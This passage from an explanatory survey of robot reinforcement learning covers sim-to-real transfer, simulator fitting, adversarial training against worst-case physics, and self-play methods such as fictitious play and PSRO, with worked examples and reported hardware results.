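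The team tested the transferred policy in ten games against one recreational player. The robot won one, but its true win rate is very uncertain with so few games and a single opponent. Games lasted 31 seconds on average. The robot blocked 7.4 times and struck 5 times per game, but only 1.8 of those hits went toward the goal. One specific weakness was that it often chose the right velocity but still missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimeters.

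Part of the cause is the magnetic link, which lets the striker trail its carriage by about 0.4 centimeters when it changes direction. Damping in the mechanism and errors in the camera's position estimates add to this. Small velocity errors can also accumulate, so a steady error of 0.013 meters per second would put the striker 0.65 centimeters off after half a second if the policy did not correct for it. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for the policy to play, but probably not to strike reliably.

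For opponents, the team used self-play, which trains a policy against current or past copies of itself, and compared three ways of choosing the copy:

| Opponent selection | Result |
|---|---|
| Past copies, with recent ones more likely | Competent play |
| Past copies, chosen at random | Comparable to the above |
| Only the best copy | Unstable training |

In the version that favored recent copies, each step back in the pool reduced a copy's weight by 10 percent, so a copy seven places back was about half as likely to be chosen as the newest. Ramachandran and colleagues say training against only the best copy was unstable because the opponents varied too little. They give no scores for the comparison, so it supports keeping a varied pool but doesn't show how much variety helps.

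### Choosing between fitting and randomizing

Fitting works better for properties that engineers can measure and that stay the same between matches, such as how the robot's motors respond. Randomizing suits properties that vary or that nobody can measure beforehand, such as the wear on a ball or the grip of an unfamiliar floor. If the simulator omits an effect, engineers have to add it before either method can help.

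Morgenstein (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argues that researchers can overdo the fitting. Simulators implement physics differently, so parameters fitted in one may be wrong in another, and a team that has invested in the fit becomes tied to its simulator. Muratore and colleagues saw such differences when they moved policies between two physics engines. Morgenstein also argues that simulating hardware limits faithfully can make it harder for a policy to explore and discover useful behavior, and proposes separating behavior discovery from system identification.

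His position paper is about large humanoid robots. KlaskTron shows the risk of never adding the hardware's limits to the simulator, but it does not rule out a two-stage approach in which a policy learns tactics with idealized motors and then retrains with realistic ones. In a competitive game, the second stage could change the tactics too, because an attack that depends on instant reversals stops working once reversals take time.

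Randomization becomes harder with more robots. *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* notes that a designer has to vary the relations between robots as well as each robot's properties, and that too much variation makes policies overly cautious.

### Starting episodes from unfamiliar states

The craft-robot researchers used data from a more realistic environment without refitting their simulator. In their competitive game, two teams of mobile robots race to build a two-floor structure from blocks and ramps, with only enough material for one team to finish. The training simulator, built in pyBullet, moves all the robots at once, so the uneven timing of real robots leads to arrangements that never arise in training.

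The researchers' method, Out of Distribution State Initialization, works as follows:

1. Train a policy in the fast simulator.
2. Run it on real robots, or in a slower simulator where actions take unequal times, and save the states it reaches.
3. Retrain in the fast simulator, starting episodes from those saved states.

This lets the policy practice recovering from unfamiliar arrangements, but it doesn't make the simulator's physics more accurate. For the comparison, the researchers collected the states and ran the tests in Gazebo, a slower simulator. They ran ten episodes with each of three training seeds, or 30 per method. Domain randomization in this comparison replaced 30 percent of actions with a command to stop. The table converts the reported success rates into counts.

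| Training method | Cooperative building task | Two-team game |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| With domain randomization | 15 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| With saved starting states | 20 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| With both | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The researchers claim that their method improves sim-to-real performance by 20 percent. This matches the cooperative task, where the success rate rose by 20 percentage points, from 14 successes to 20. They use "sim-to-real gap" to mean the difference between two simulators, pyBullet and Gazebo, so the figure measures transfer from one simulator to the other.

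In the two-team game, the same change added only three successes in 30. Success there is the sum of the two teams' win rates, so it measures how often either team finished building and does not measure how well a team copes with a better opponent. The hardware results are qualitative. On the real robots, as in simulation, one robot entered the other team's area and raised a block to obstruct that team's construction.

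### Fitting the simulator through a game

Ordinary fitting minimizes the average error over the recorded data, but a policy can seek out the few situations where the simulator is most wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat fitting as a zero-sum game. One player chooses a simulator M̂ from a set 𝓜, and the other chooses a policy π from a set Π that exposes the largest difference between its return there and its return in the real environment M:

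$$\min_{\hat M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\big|J_{M}(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big|.$$

Suppose one simulator's estimates are off by 2 points for nine policies and by 30 for a tenth, while another's are off by 6 for all ten. Ordinary fitting would select the first simulator because its average error is 4.8 points rather than 6, but the game selects the second because its worst error is 6 points rather than 30. If the first simulator overestimates the tenth policy's performance, training in it may well pick that policy.

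Searching over every policy is expensive, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into a reinforcement learning problem. They imagine an agent that acts in the real environment and earns a reward w(s, a) equal to the simulator's error in predicting the next state. They prove that

$$\max_{\pi}\big|J_{M}(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\gamma L\,\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}w(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

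where L limits how quickly the expected return in the simulator changes with the state.

Suppose γ is 0.99, L is 2 points per meter, and a policy can keep the robot in states where every prediction is off by 1 centimeter. The discounted errors add up to 1 meter, so the bound is about 2 points. If no policy can encounter that error more than once in ten steps, the bound drops to about 0.2 points. An error therefore matters more when a policy can return to it often.

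The practical algorithm repeatedly trains a network, called a critic, to detect where simulated and real transitions differ, adjusts the simulator to reduce those differences, and uses a policy to collect data where the critic finds the largest differences. The algorithm can waste effort on errors that don't affect the return. For example, if a television in the room shows static and the simulator is too simple to imitate it, the policy may keep collecting data about the television.

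Dann and colleagues tested prediction accuracy on five simulated tasks, starting from data that underrepresented difficult regions such as contact with the ground. Their method reduced the error in those regions by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, however, the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the model became less accurate in easy regions. The comparison favored their method, since the baseline learned only from the initial data while theirs gathered more where it was needed.

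In a fairer test, both methods were given a million steps of interaction, and new policies were then trained entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies trained with the new method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, averaged over five runs, while those trained with the baseline failed on three.

The "real environment" in that test was a physics simulator, MuJoCo, and none of the experiments used hardware. A robot acting 50 times a second would need about five and a half hours to take a million steps, and it would spend much of that time deliberately seeking situations that the simulator predicts badly, which could damage it. The tests also had no opponent. In a Markov game, the search would have to cover the opponent's policies as well as the robot's.

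In *DEAL*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fit physical parameters through a different contest, and they did test on hardware. A network called a discriminator learns to distinguish transitions in the simulator from transitions in the target environment. An evolutionary search then looks for simulator parameters that produce transitions the discriminator classifies as coming from the target environment. The search starts from random parameter values and removes the randomness in stages, as image generators do when they turn noise into a picture.

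A tiny difference before a collision can send two otherwise similar runs far apart, which makes whole trajectories hard to match. Comparing single transitions avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues tested DEAL on five transfers between simulators and two from simulation to hardware, one to a cart balancing a pole and the other to a Go2 quadruped. They report that DEAL transferred better than their baselines with little real data, though neither machine faced an opponent.

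## Training against worst-case physics

Even a well-fitted simulator contains errors, and domain randomization may seldom sample the combination of errors that makes a policy fail. Adversarial training searches for that combination by letting a second learner disturb the simulated robot while the first learns to control it.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. Suppose a 20-kilogram robot pushes off with 40 newtons, so the simulator gives it an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared. If the real robot also carries an unmodeled 2-kilogram battery, it accelerates at only 1.82. The simulated robot would accelerate equally slowly if a force of 3.6 newtons opposed it. A policy that copes with every force of that size should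 therefore cope with the battery.

The method trains two neural networks. One, the protagonist, controls the robot. The other, the adversary, applies forces at points on the body that the researchers choose. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, for example, it pushes on the torso and both feet. Both networks see the same state and act at the same moment, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. This makes the game zero-sum:

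$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\right],\qquad \|w_t\|\le w_{\max}.$$

Here π is the protagonist's policy, ν is the adversary's, a_t is the robot's action, w_t is the adversary's force and w_max is its limit. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Freeze the adversary, run both networks in the simulator, and update the protagonist for several rounds to raise its reward.
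2. Freeze the protagonist and update the adversary for several rounds to lower that reward.
3. Repeat. Pinto and colleagues used 100 iterations for a simple pendulum and 500 for their other tasks.

Each update uses trust region policy optimization, which limits how much the policy can change at once. The researchers then deploy the protagonist alone.

The force limit determines how pessimistic the training is. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising it makes the protagonist train on worse and worse outcomes, until the adversary can win every time.

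A learned adversary can time its pushes in ways that random forces rarely match. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary waits until the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, then pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart has to speed up to get back under the pole, and it may run out of track. A push the other way would be easier to handle because the cart could slow down instead.

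Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. On the four harder tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average reward than ordinary training, even when the test included no disturbance. The adversarially trained policies were also more robust to changes in the robot's mass or the floor's friction.

The best single policies were closer in score. Adversarial training scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and a two-legged walker (5,854 to 5,418), but slightly lower on a one-legged hopper (3,590 to 3,614) and a swimmer (354 to 358). On the last two tasks, its advantage probably came from fewer bad runs rather than a better best policy.

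All of these tests ran in the MuJoCo simulator, with changed settings for the unfamiliar conditions, so the results don't show that training with force disturbances prepares a policy for the errors it would meet on a real robot.

### The link to H-infinity control

*H-infinity control* is a branch of control engineering that limits how much any disturbance can be amplified. It is one form of the game against nature described earlier. Morimoto and Doya brought this formulation into reinforcement learning in 2005, and Pinto and colleagues describe their method as extending it to deep neural networks.

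A system with a single number as its state shows what changes when a designer prepares for an adversary instead of random noise. Let x be a cart's distance from its target, u the controller's action and w a disturbance:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad \text{cost per step}=x_t^2+u_t^2.$$

The controller is u = −Kx, so a larger K means a stronger correction. If w is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of x settles at 1/(K(2 − K)), and the average cost per step is

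$$C(K)=\frac{1+K^2}{K(2-K)}.$$

An adversary would choose w to do as much damage as possible for its effort. The worst-case energy gain is the largest possible ratio of total cost to the total of w². For K between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is a steady push in one direction. A push of 1 moves the cart until the correction cancels it, at x = 1/K, and the gain is

$$G(K)=\frac{1+K^2}{K^2}.$$

| K | Average cost under random noise | Worst-case energy gain |
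|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | **1.618** | 3.618 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 2 | **2** |

A controller facing random pushes can save effort by correcting only 62 percent of each error, because the pushes partly cancel out. Under a steady push, the same controller stays 1.618 units off target and incurs a penalty of 3.618 per step. Correcting the whole error each time lowers that penalty to 2, but raises the average penalty under random pushes by 24 percent.

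No controller can bring the worst-case gain below 2. Suppose the adversary pushes the cart 1 unit away from the target at every step, after the controller has chosen its action. The cart is at least 1 unit from the target after every push. If the controller corrects a 1-unit displacement in full, the cost is 1 for the displacement plus 1 for the action. Correcting only part of it takes a smaller action now, but the next push adds to the remaining displacement, and over a long run the cost still averages at least 2 per step.

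H-infinity designers often charge the adversary for its effort instead of capping its force. With a price g per unit of energy, the game becomes

$$\min_{u}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_t\left(x_t^2+u_t^2-g\,w_t^2\right).$$

The solution is K = 1 at g = 2 and K = 0.82 at g = 3, and K falls toward 0.618 as g grows. The penalty g therefore controls the adversary's strength, as the force limit does in Pinto and colleagues' method, and a higher penalty corresponds to a weaker adversary.

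### An adversary too strong to learn against

Suppose the controller can move the cart by at most 1 unit per step and the adversary can push it by 1.2. The cart then runs away under every policy, so the controller learns little about which actions are better. Pinto and colleagues warn of this extreme case and say that very large forces also make learning unstable.

A curriculum avoids the problem by starting with a weak adversary and strengthening it as the policy improves. In the example, the limit might begin at 0.2 and rise to 0.8. The protagonist succeeds early on and builds on what it can already do each time the limit rises. But the designer still has to choose a final limit that a good policy can withstand.

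Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, adjust the difficulty automatically. Like the antagonist used to estimate regret, an additional policy called the oracle shows what return is possible in the conditions that the adversary creates. The adversary then maximizes

$$\alpha\,(-R)+(1-\alpha)\,V^{*},$$

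where R is the protagonist's return, V* is the oracle's, and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the maximin objective, and setting it to 0.5 makes the adversary maximize regret.

Suppose every policy scores 0 on ice, while on gravel the protagonist scores 40 and the oracle 90. With α = 1, the adversary chooses ice, where the protagonist can learn nothing. With α = 0.5, the adversary scores 0 on ice and 25 on gravel, so it chooses gravel. Once the protagonist reaches 85 on gravel, the adversary's score there drops to 2.5, and the adversary looks for another terrain.

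### Overfitting to one adversary

A protagonist can also overfit to the adversary it trains with, so that it is prepared for one particular disturbance rather than for any disturbance of that size. If the cart's adversary always pushes right by 1, the protagonist can use K = 1 and add a constant push of 1 to the left. The cart then stays on target at a cost of 1 per step, half the cost without the added push. But if the disturbance switches to the left, the cost rises to 5 per step.

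Pinto and colleagues keep retraining the adversary for this reason, but that may not be enough, because a single adversary can settle into a narrow set of attacks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) found that new adversaries could easily exploit policies trained against just one. They trained several adversaries from different random starting points and drew one at random for each episode. If some push left and others push right, a constant lean no longer helps. In simulated robot tasks, training against several adversaries made policies harder to exploit and about as robust as domain randomization did.

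### Unstable alternating updates

In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kaiqing Zhang, Bin Hu and Tamer Başar studied the alternating updates on linear quadratic systems, which include the cart. They found that the updates can produce a controller that lets the state grow without limit, even though the game has a well-behaved solution.

This can happen with the cart. Suppose the penalty on the adversary's energy is 3 per unit, which makes the solution K = 0.82, and the two sides take turns switching to their best responses. Training starts at K = 1, where a unit of energy adds at most 2 to the cost. Pushing would lose more than it gains, so the adversary stops. With no disturbance to resist, the protagonist lowers K to 0.618. A unit of energy can now add up to 3.618 to the cost, which exceeds the penalty, so the adversary gains by pushing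 harder without limit and the cart's position grows without bound.

Zhang, Hu and Başar start with a controller that can already withstand the adversary, and they let the adversary find its best response before each small update of the protagonist. The controller then moves gradually from K = 1 to K = 0.82, staying above 0.71, the point below which the adversary can gain without limit. They proved that this double-loop method converges for linear quadratic systems, but the proof does not extend to neural networks controlling a walking robot.

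Huang and colleagues pursue a similar idea for neural networks by treating training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The protagonist leads, as it does when a team deploys a finished policy. Its update includes the adversary's expected response:

$$\frac{d f}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^{*}}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}.$$

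Here f is the protagonist's expected return, θ and ψ are the parameters of the two networks, and ψ\* is the adversary's best response to θ. An ordinary update uses only the first term, so it favors any change that helps against the current adversary. The last term subtracts the return the protagonist would lose once the adversary adapts.

Huang and colleagues report more stable training on simulated robot-control and highway-merging tasks. The theory guarantees convergence only to a local solution, and only under smoothness conditions. The method also needs second derivatives. A network of the size that Pinto and colleagues used for the half-cheetah has about 5,700 parameters, so the matrix of second derivatives has more than 32 million entries.

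### Excess caution and the dual formulation

Training can run smoothly and still produce a policy that gives up too much ordinary performance. In the cart example, increasing K from 0.618 to 0.8 achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction in worst-case gain and raises the average cost by 6 percent. Increasing K to 1 achieves the rest, but the average cost is then 24 percent above its minimum.

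Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, limit the adversary by how improbable its behavior may be, rather than by force. Nature may replace the simulator's distribution over next states, p̂, with any distribution p that stays within a set KL divergence of it. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) Searching every such p directly is impractical, but the problem has an equivalent form, called its dual, with only one unknown number:

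$$\min_{p:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|\hat p)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_{p}[V]=\max_{\eta\ge 0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

V is the value of the next state, ε is the budget, and η controls how heavily the calculation weights bad outcomes. Suppose a walking robot has a 0.9 probability of keeping its footing, an outcome worth 10, and a 0.1 probability of slipping, which is worth 0. The simulator's expected value is 9. With a budget of 0.044, the best η is 0.081. The weight e^(−ηV) is then 1 for slipping and 0.44 for keeping its footing. Multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.1 and 0.4, which become 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling. The worst case within the budget therefore doubles the chance of a slip, and the robust value is 8. Making a slip certain would lower the value to 0, but would need a budget of 2.3.

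Kim and Sreenath use this calculation in training as follows:

1. Sample possible next states from a group of simulators with different physical parameters.
2. Use a small network to estimate η for the current state, and correct the estimate so that it respects the budget.
3. Train the policy using the robust value in place of the ordinary expected value.
4. Sample more often from the simulators where the policy does badly, within a separate KL budget.

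Small errors in the estimate of η do little harm, because the expression is flat near its maximum. The designer can also trade caution against performance directly by changing ε.

Kim and Sreenath argue that an explicit adversary can miss the worst disturbance because it explores only a limited set. Their own method has a related limit, since it can only reweight outcomes that its simulators produce. It can make a rare slip common, but if every simulator omits motor delay, the worst case will omit it too. They report that the method outperformed other robust methods, including under physics outside the training range.

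### Scaled cars at a roundabout

*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver et al., 2019) tested adversarial training on 1:25 scale cars at the University of Delaware. Two groups of cars approached a roundabout from the north and the west. One policy controlled the leading car of each group, and the other cars followed a standard model of human driving. The policy learned to slow the western group so that the northern cars could enter without a long wait.

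In simulation, an adversary made small changes to the policy's observations, its actions, or both. The researchers compared this with random noise, no noise, and cars that all used the human-driving model. They transferred each policy zero-shot, varied the group sizes at random, and delayed each group's release by a random amount.

| Training | Mean travel time (s) | Trials | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
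| None (human-driving model) | 23.6 | 47 | 0 |
| No noise | 22.8 | 32 | 0 |
| Random noise on actions | 23.1 | 37 | 0 |
| Random noise on observations | 23.0 | 18 | 0 |
| Random noise on both | 25.8 | 26 | 0 |
| Adversary on actions | 22.1 | 23 | 0 |
| Adversary on observations | 21.4 | 26 | 10 |
| Adversary on both | 22.1 | 29 | 0 |

Chalaki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training considerably improved transfer compared with random noise. The difference was largest when both actions and observations were disturbed during training, at 22.1 seconds for the adversarial policy and 25.8 for the random-noise policy. But the random noise on actions had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the adversary could shift an action by only 0.1, so the random-noise policy may have been slower because the noise was larger, rather than because it was random. The adversarial policy was 0.7 seconds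 faster than the policy trained without noise, which is a small gain given that each method contributed one trained policy and the group sizes varied between trials.

The fastest policy was the only one that crashed. It accelerated hard, and the two cars it controlled ran into each other. The reward penalized delay, stopping, jerky driving and speeding, but it had no term for collisions, so the adversary had no direct incentive to expose a risk of crashing, nor the protagonist to avoid one.

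### Pendulum and cart-pole

Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, did without an adversary network. Their method learns a value function V(x), which estimates the future reward from each state x, and computes the worst disturbance from its slope. For a disturbance of size α that acts directly on the state, the answer is

$$\xi=-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla V(x)}{\|\nabla V(x)\|}.$$

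The policy moves the system toward higher value, and the adversary pushes it in the direction where value falls fastest. Similar formulas cover errors in actions, observations and physical parameters, which could be off by up to 15 percent. Using formulas removes the need to train a second network, but the designer has to know approximately what the equations of motion are.

The team tested the policies on a cart-pole and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging from its end. On both machines, the policy has to swing the pendulum up and balance it. They attached small weights to the pendulums to create a mismatch with the simulator. Their baselines were the same algorithm without an adversary and three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, with and without domain randomization.

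The robust policy earned the highest reward for keeping the system near its target, and its movements barely changed as the pendulums' weight changed. The baselines' movements deteriorated when the pendulums got heavier. On the cart-pole, the robust policy's stronger actions overcame friction in the drive and kept the cart centered, while the other policies let it oscillate. Heavier pendulums still caused a few more failures because of slack in the gears.

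Robust training had drawbacks both in simulation and on the hardware. In the unmodified Furuta simulation, the robust policy scored −37.0 for staying near the target, worse than the −22.3 scored by the policy trained without an adversary. On the real Furuta pendulum, the robust policy switched rapidly between large actions while balancing, and the arm chattered. Lutter and colleagues attribute this to small delays in the control loop and very low friction in the pendulum. The robust policy used about 90 percent of its total effort for balancing, compared with 10 percent for the version trained without an adversary.

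The same thing happens in the cart example if the controller acts on a measurement that is one step old. With K = 0.618, an initial error still dies away, but with K = 1, the position repeats 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever. K = 1 withstands pushes best but handles the delay worse, so training against an adversary that controls only some kinds of error can leave a policy less robust to the others.

Lutter and colleagues also found the adversary too strong for one version of their algorithm, which learned only from states that its current policy reached. The adversary kept knocking the pendulum down, so this version never discovered the reward for balancing. It learned once the team reduced the disturbance limits. Another version, which learned from states spread over the whole range of motion, succeeded under the original limits.

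### The Unitree G1 humanoid

The most demanding of these hardware tests used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025), Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained an attack network that could alter the robot's sensor readings, ground map, commanded actions, and motor strength. They published a revised version at the AAAI conference as *Keep on Going* (2026).

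The attack network decides when to attack as well as how. A variable b_t is 1 when it attacks and 0 when it does not, and each attack incurs a penalty λ:

$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(\hat R_t-\lambda b_t\big)\Big].$$

The attack reward R̂ is high when the robot tilts, wobbles or falls. Because of the penalty, the network attacks only when the robot is vulnerable. On flat ground the network did not attack, but a few attacks made the robot fall as it prepared to climb stairs.

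This restraint keeps policies from becoming too cautious. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared the selective attacker with one that attacked at every step. Policies trained against constant attack did worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with domain randomization, and they lost more performance as the attacks got stronger. But the penalty needed tuning. Raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the whole-body policy, while raising it to 10 left too few attacks to learn from.

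The researchers also gave the attacker its own reward for destabilizing the robot. They argue that in a strictly zero-sum game, the attacker may stop improving, and the robot then overfits to a weak opponent. Their attacker maximizes its own expected reward minus the robot's expected task reward. Training starts from a motion policy that can already walk and alternates between the two networks.

In simulation, the attacker defeated the policy trained with domain randomization every time, though the attacker and the randomization had the same kinds and sizes of disturbance available. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 95.7 percent of runs, partly because it had practiced against this kind of attack. Under random disturbances the gap was much smaller, with success rates of 94.4 and 97.4 percent.

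The hardware tests compared the same two kinds of training on five terrains. The 2025 version reports 20 trials per terrain for each policy. The table gives the 2025 results as counts and the 2026 results as percentages.

| Terrain | Randomization, 2025 | Adversarial, 2025 | Randomization, 2026 | Adversarial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 47% | 84% |
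| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 82% | 95% |

In the 2025 totals, domain randomization succeeded in 64 of 100 trials and adversarial training in 90. Chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. In the 2026 version, the average rises from 65 to 90 percent. The paper describes this gain of 25 percentage points as a 40 percent improvement, which is roughly the relative change.

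That version describes five groups of ten trials per terrain. Percentages calculated from fifty trials must be even, but five of the ten published figures are odd, so either the number of trials or the calculation must differ from the description. The 2025 counts are easier to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues also had the robot imitate a 48-second dance. The policy trained with domain randomization lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the adversarially trained policy finished. In the 2026 version, the dance lasted 120 seconds. The policy trained with domain randomization stopped after 65 seconds, and the adversarially trained policy finished with 32 percent less tracking error.

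These results are the strongest hardware evidence that training against worst-case physics can beat domain randomization. The adversarial phase began with a finished policy, so some of the gain may come from additional training, unless the comparison policy received as much. The terrain was difficult but did not react to the robot. Like the roundabout and pendulum tests, the experiment measured resistance to model mismatch and had no opponent trying to make the robot fall.

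### The cost in ordinary performance

In *Adversarial Training Is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) showed, both theoretically and in a robot experiment, that training networks to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs tends to introduce new errors. Some of these errors are brief, some are a constant bias, and some appear only under particular conditions.

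Training for the worst case can make a policy less accurate when nobody is attacking. If an attacker can shift the apparent position of a painted line by 2 centimeters, a robot following the line can't tell a line 2 centimeters to the left from one straight ahead. A network trained for the worst case has to choose a steering command that is tolerable for both, even when nobody is attacking.

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer training methods had solved the problem in autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the tradeoff somewhat, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

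The humanoid results do not contradict this. Lechner and colleagues measured accuracy on clean inputs, where protection against an attacker brings no benefit. The G1 walked on real terrain with imperfect sensors and motors, so even its ordinary trials included disturbances like those it had trained against. Adversarial training is therefore more likely to help when the simulated attacks resemble errors the robot will meet, and when the attacker can't use them at every step.

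## Training against opponents that learn

To prepare for an opponent's tactics, a policy has to train against opponents that play the same game. Practice against worst-case forces does not prepare it for those tactics. Human partners are scarce, so most researchers use copies of the policy as opponents.

### Chasing the latest copy

The simplest form of self-play uses only the newest copy:

1. Copy the current policy and freeze the copy as the opponent.
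2. Train the policy until it beats the copy.
3. Replace the copy with the improved policy and repeat.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues point out in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) that training a policy against an opponent that also learns produces a natural curriculum, because the opponent is always about as good as the policy. The policy would learn little from a much weaker opponent, because it would win whatever it did.

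A policy that learns to beat its latest copy does not necessarily improve. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that starts by always playing Rock learns to play Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again, and so on forever. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, each of these policies has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because some move beats it every time.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each policy has a rating and the higher rating wins. In the cyclic part, a policy's wins against some opponents offset its losses to others. Robot sumo has both: better balance helps against everyone, while a harder charge helps against an opponent that stands still but hurts against one that sidesteps at the edge of the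 ring, as one of Bansal and colleagues' simulated wrestlers learned to do.

### Past checkpoints and fictitious play

A common remedy is to save old copies, called checkpoints, and pick one at random for each match. Bansal and colleagues compared four ranges of checkpoints in simulated sumo, training one policy with each range. The table gives each policy's average win rate against the other three. Draws were frequent, so most of the averages are below 50 percent.

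| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Four-legged "ant" |
|---|---|---|
| The latest copy only | 25% | 34% |
| The most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| The most recent half | **63%** | 36% |
| The whole history | 35% | **50%** |

Training against only the latest copy gave the worst results for both the humanoid and the ant. The KlaskTron team found much the same when it trained against only its best copy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the best range of copies differed between the two bodies because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and offers no practice, while even an untrained ant is an obstacle in a small ring.

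Drawing from the whole history resembles *fictitious play*, a method from 1951. In each round, fictitious play adds a best response to the average of all earlier strategies to its collection. The following example shows this in rock-paper-scissors, assuming the player switches to a new move whenever two responses tie.

| Round | Move added | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
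|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 |

After 100 rounds, the exploitability of the average is 0.01, but the newest move is still a single move with an exploitability of 1. To benefit, a team has to deploy the average, for instance by drawing one stored policy at the start of each match. A team that trains against random checkpoints and then deploys the last one loses the guarantee.

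*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, which trains a second network to imitate the policy's average past behavior, so that a single network can play that average strategy. The method came close to equilibrium in a small poker game, where ordinary deep Q-learning did not.

### Double oracle and PSRO

*Double oracle* replaces the plain average with an equilibrium. In each round, it finds a Nash equilibrium among the strategies collected so far, then adds a best response to that equilibrium, chosen from all strategies in the full game. Starting from Rock, it solves rock-paper-scissors in three rounds.

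| Strategies collected | Equilibrium among them | Exploitability in the full game | Best response added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always Rock | 1 | Paper |
| Rock, Paper | Always Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | One third each | 0 | None |

Adding Paper does not lower exploitability, but without Paper the method would not search for Scissors. The second row also shows why discarding weak policies is dangerous. When Rock and Paper are the only policies found so far, Rock looks worse than Paper, but it is the only policy that beats Scissors.

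A robot's policies are too numerous to list, and nobody can compute exact best responses to them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore put reinforcement learning in place of the exact calculation. Their method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), works as follows:

1. Give each player one policy that acts at random.
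2. Play every pairing of the collected policies in simulation and record the average scores in a payoff table.
3. From the table, compute a probability for each policy.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
5. Add the new policies to the collection and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines the training method. Putting all the probability on the newest policy means training only against the latest copy, equal probabilities give fictitious play, and probabilities from an equilibrium of the payoff table give double oracle.

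PSRO takes a lot of compute because each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. The payoff table also grows, and 50 policies per player make 2,500 pairings. Lanctot and colleagues built a version that needs less compute, which trains a fixed number of levels in parallel and doesn't use the table.

The choice of probabilities may matter less than having a varied collection. Balduzzi and colleagues tested several rules on two games in which players divide limited resources among contests, where cycles are common. Equal and equilibrium probabilities did about equally well, and both did far better than self-play. A new rule that trains each policy against opponents it already beats or ties did best. This rule encourages policies to specialize instead of converging on one style.

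### Leagues and exploiters

A *league* trains several policies at the same time and reserves some of them, called exploiters, for finding weaknesses. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, in 2019. A simple league has three repeating steps:

1. The main policy trains against the whole pool, meeting the opponents that beat it more often.
2. An exploiter trains against the current main policy and nobody else.
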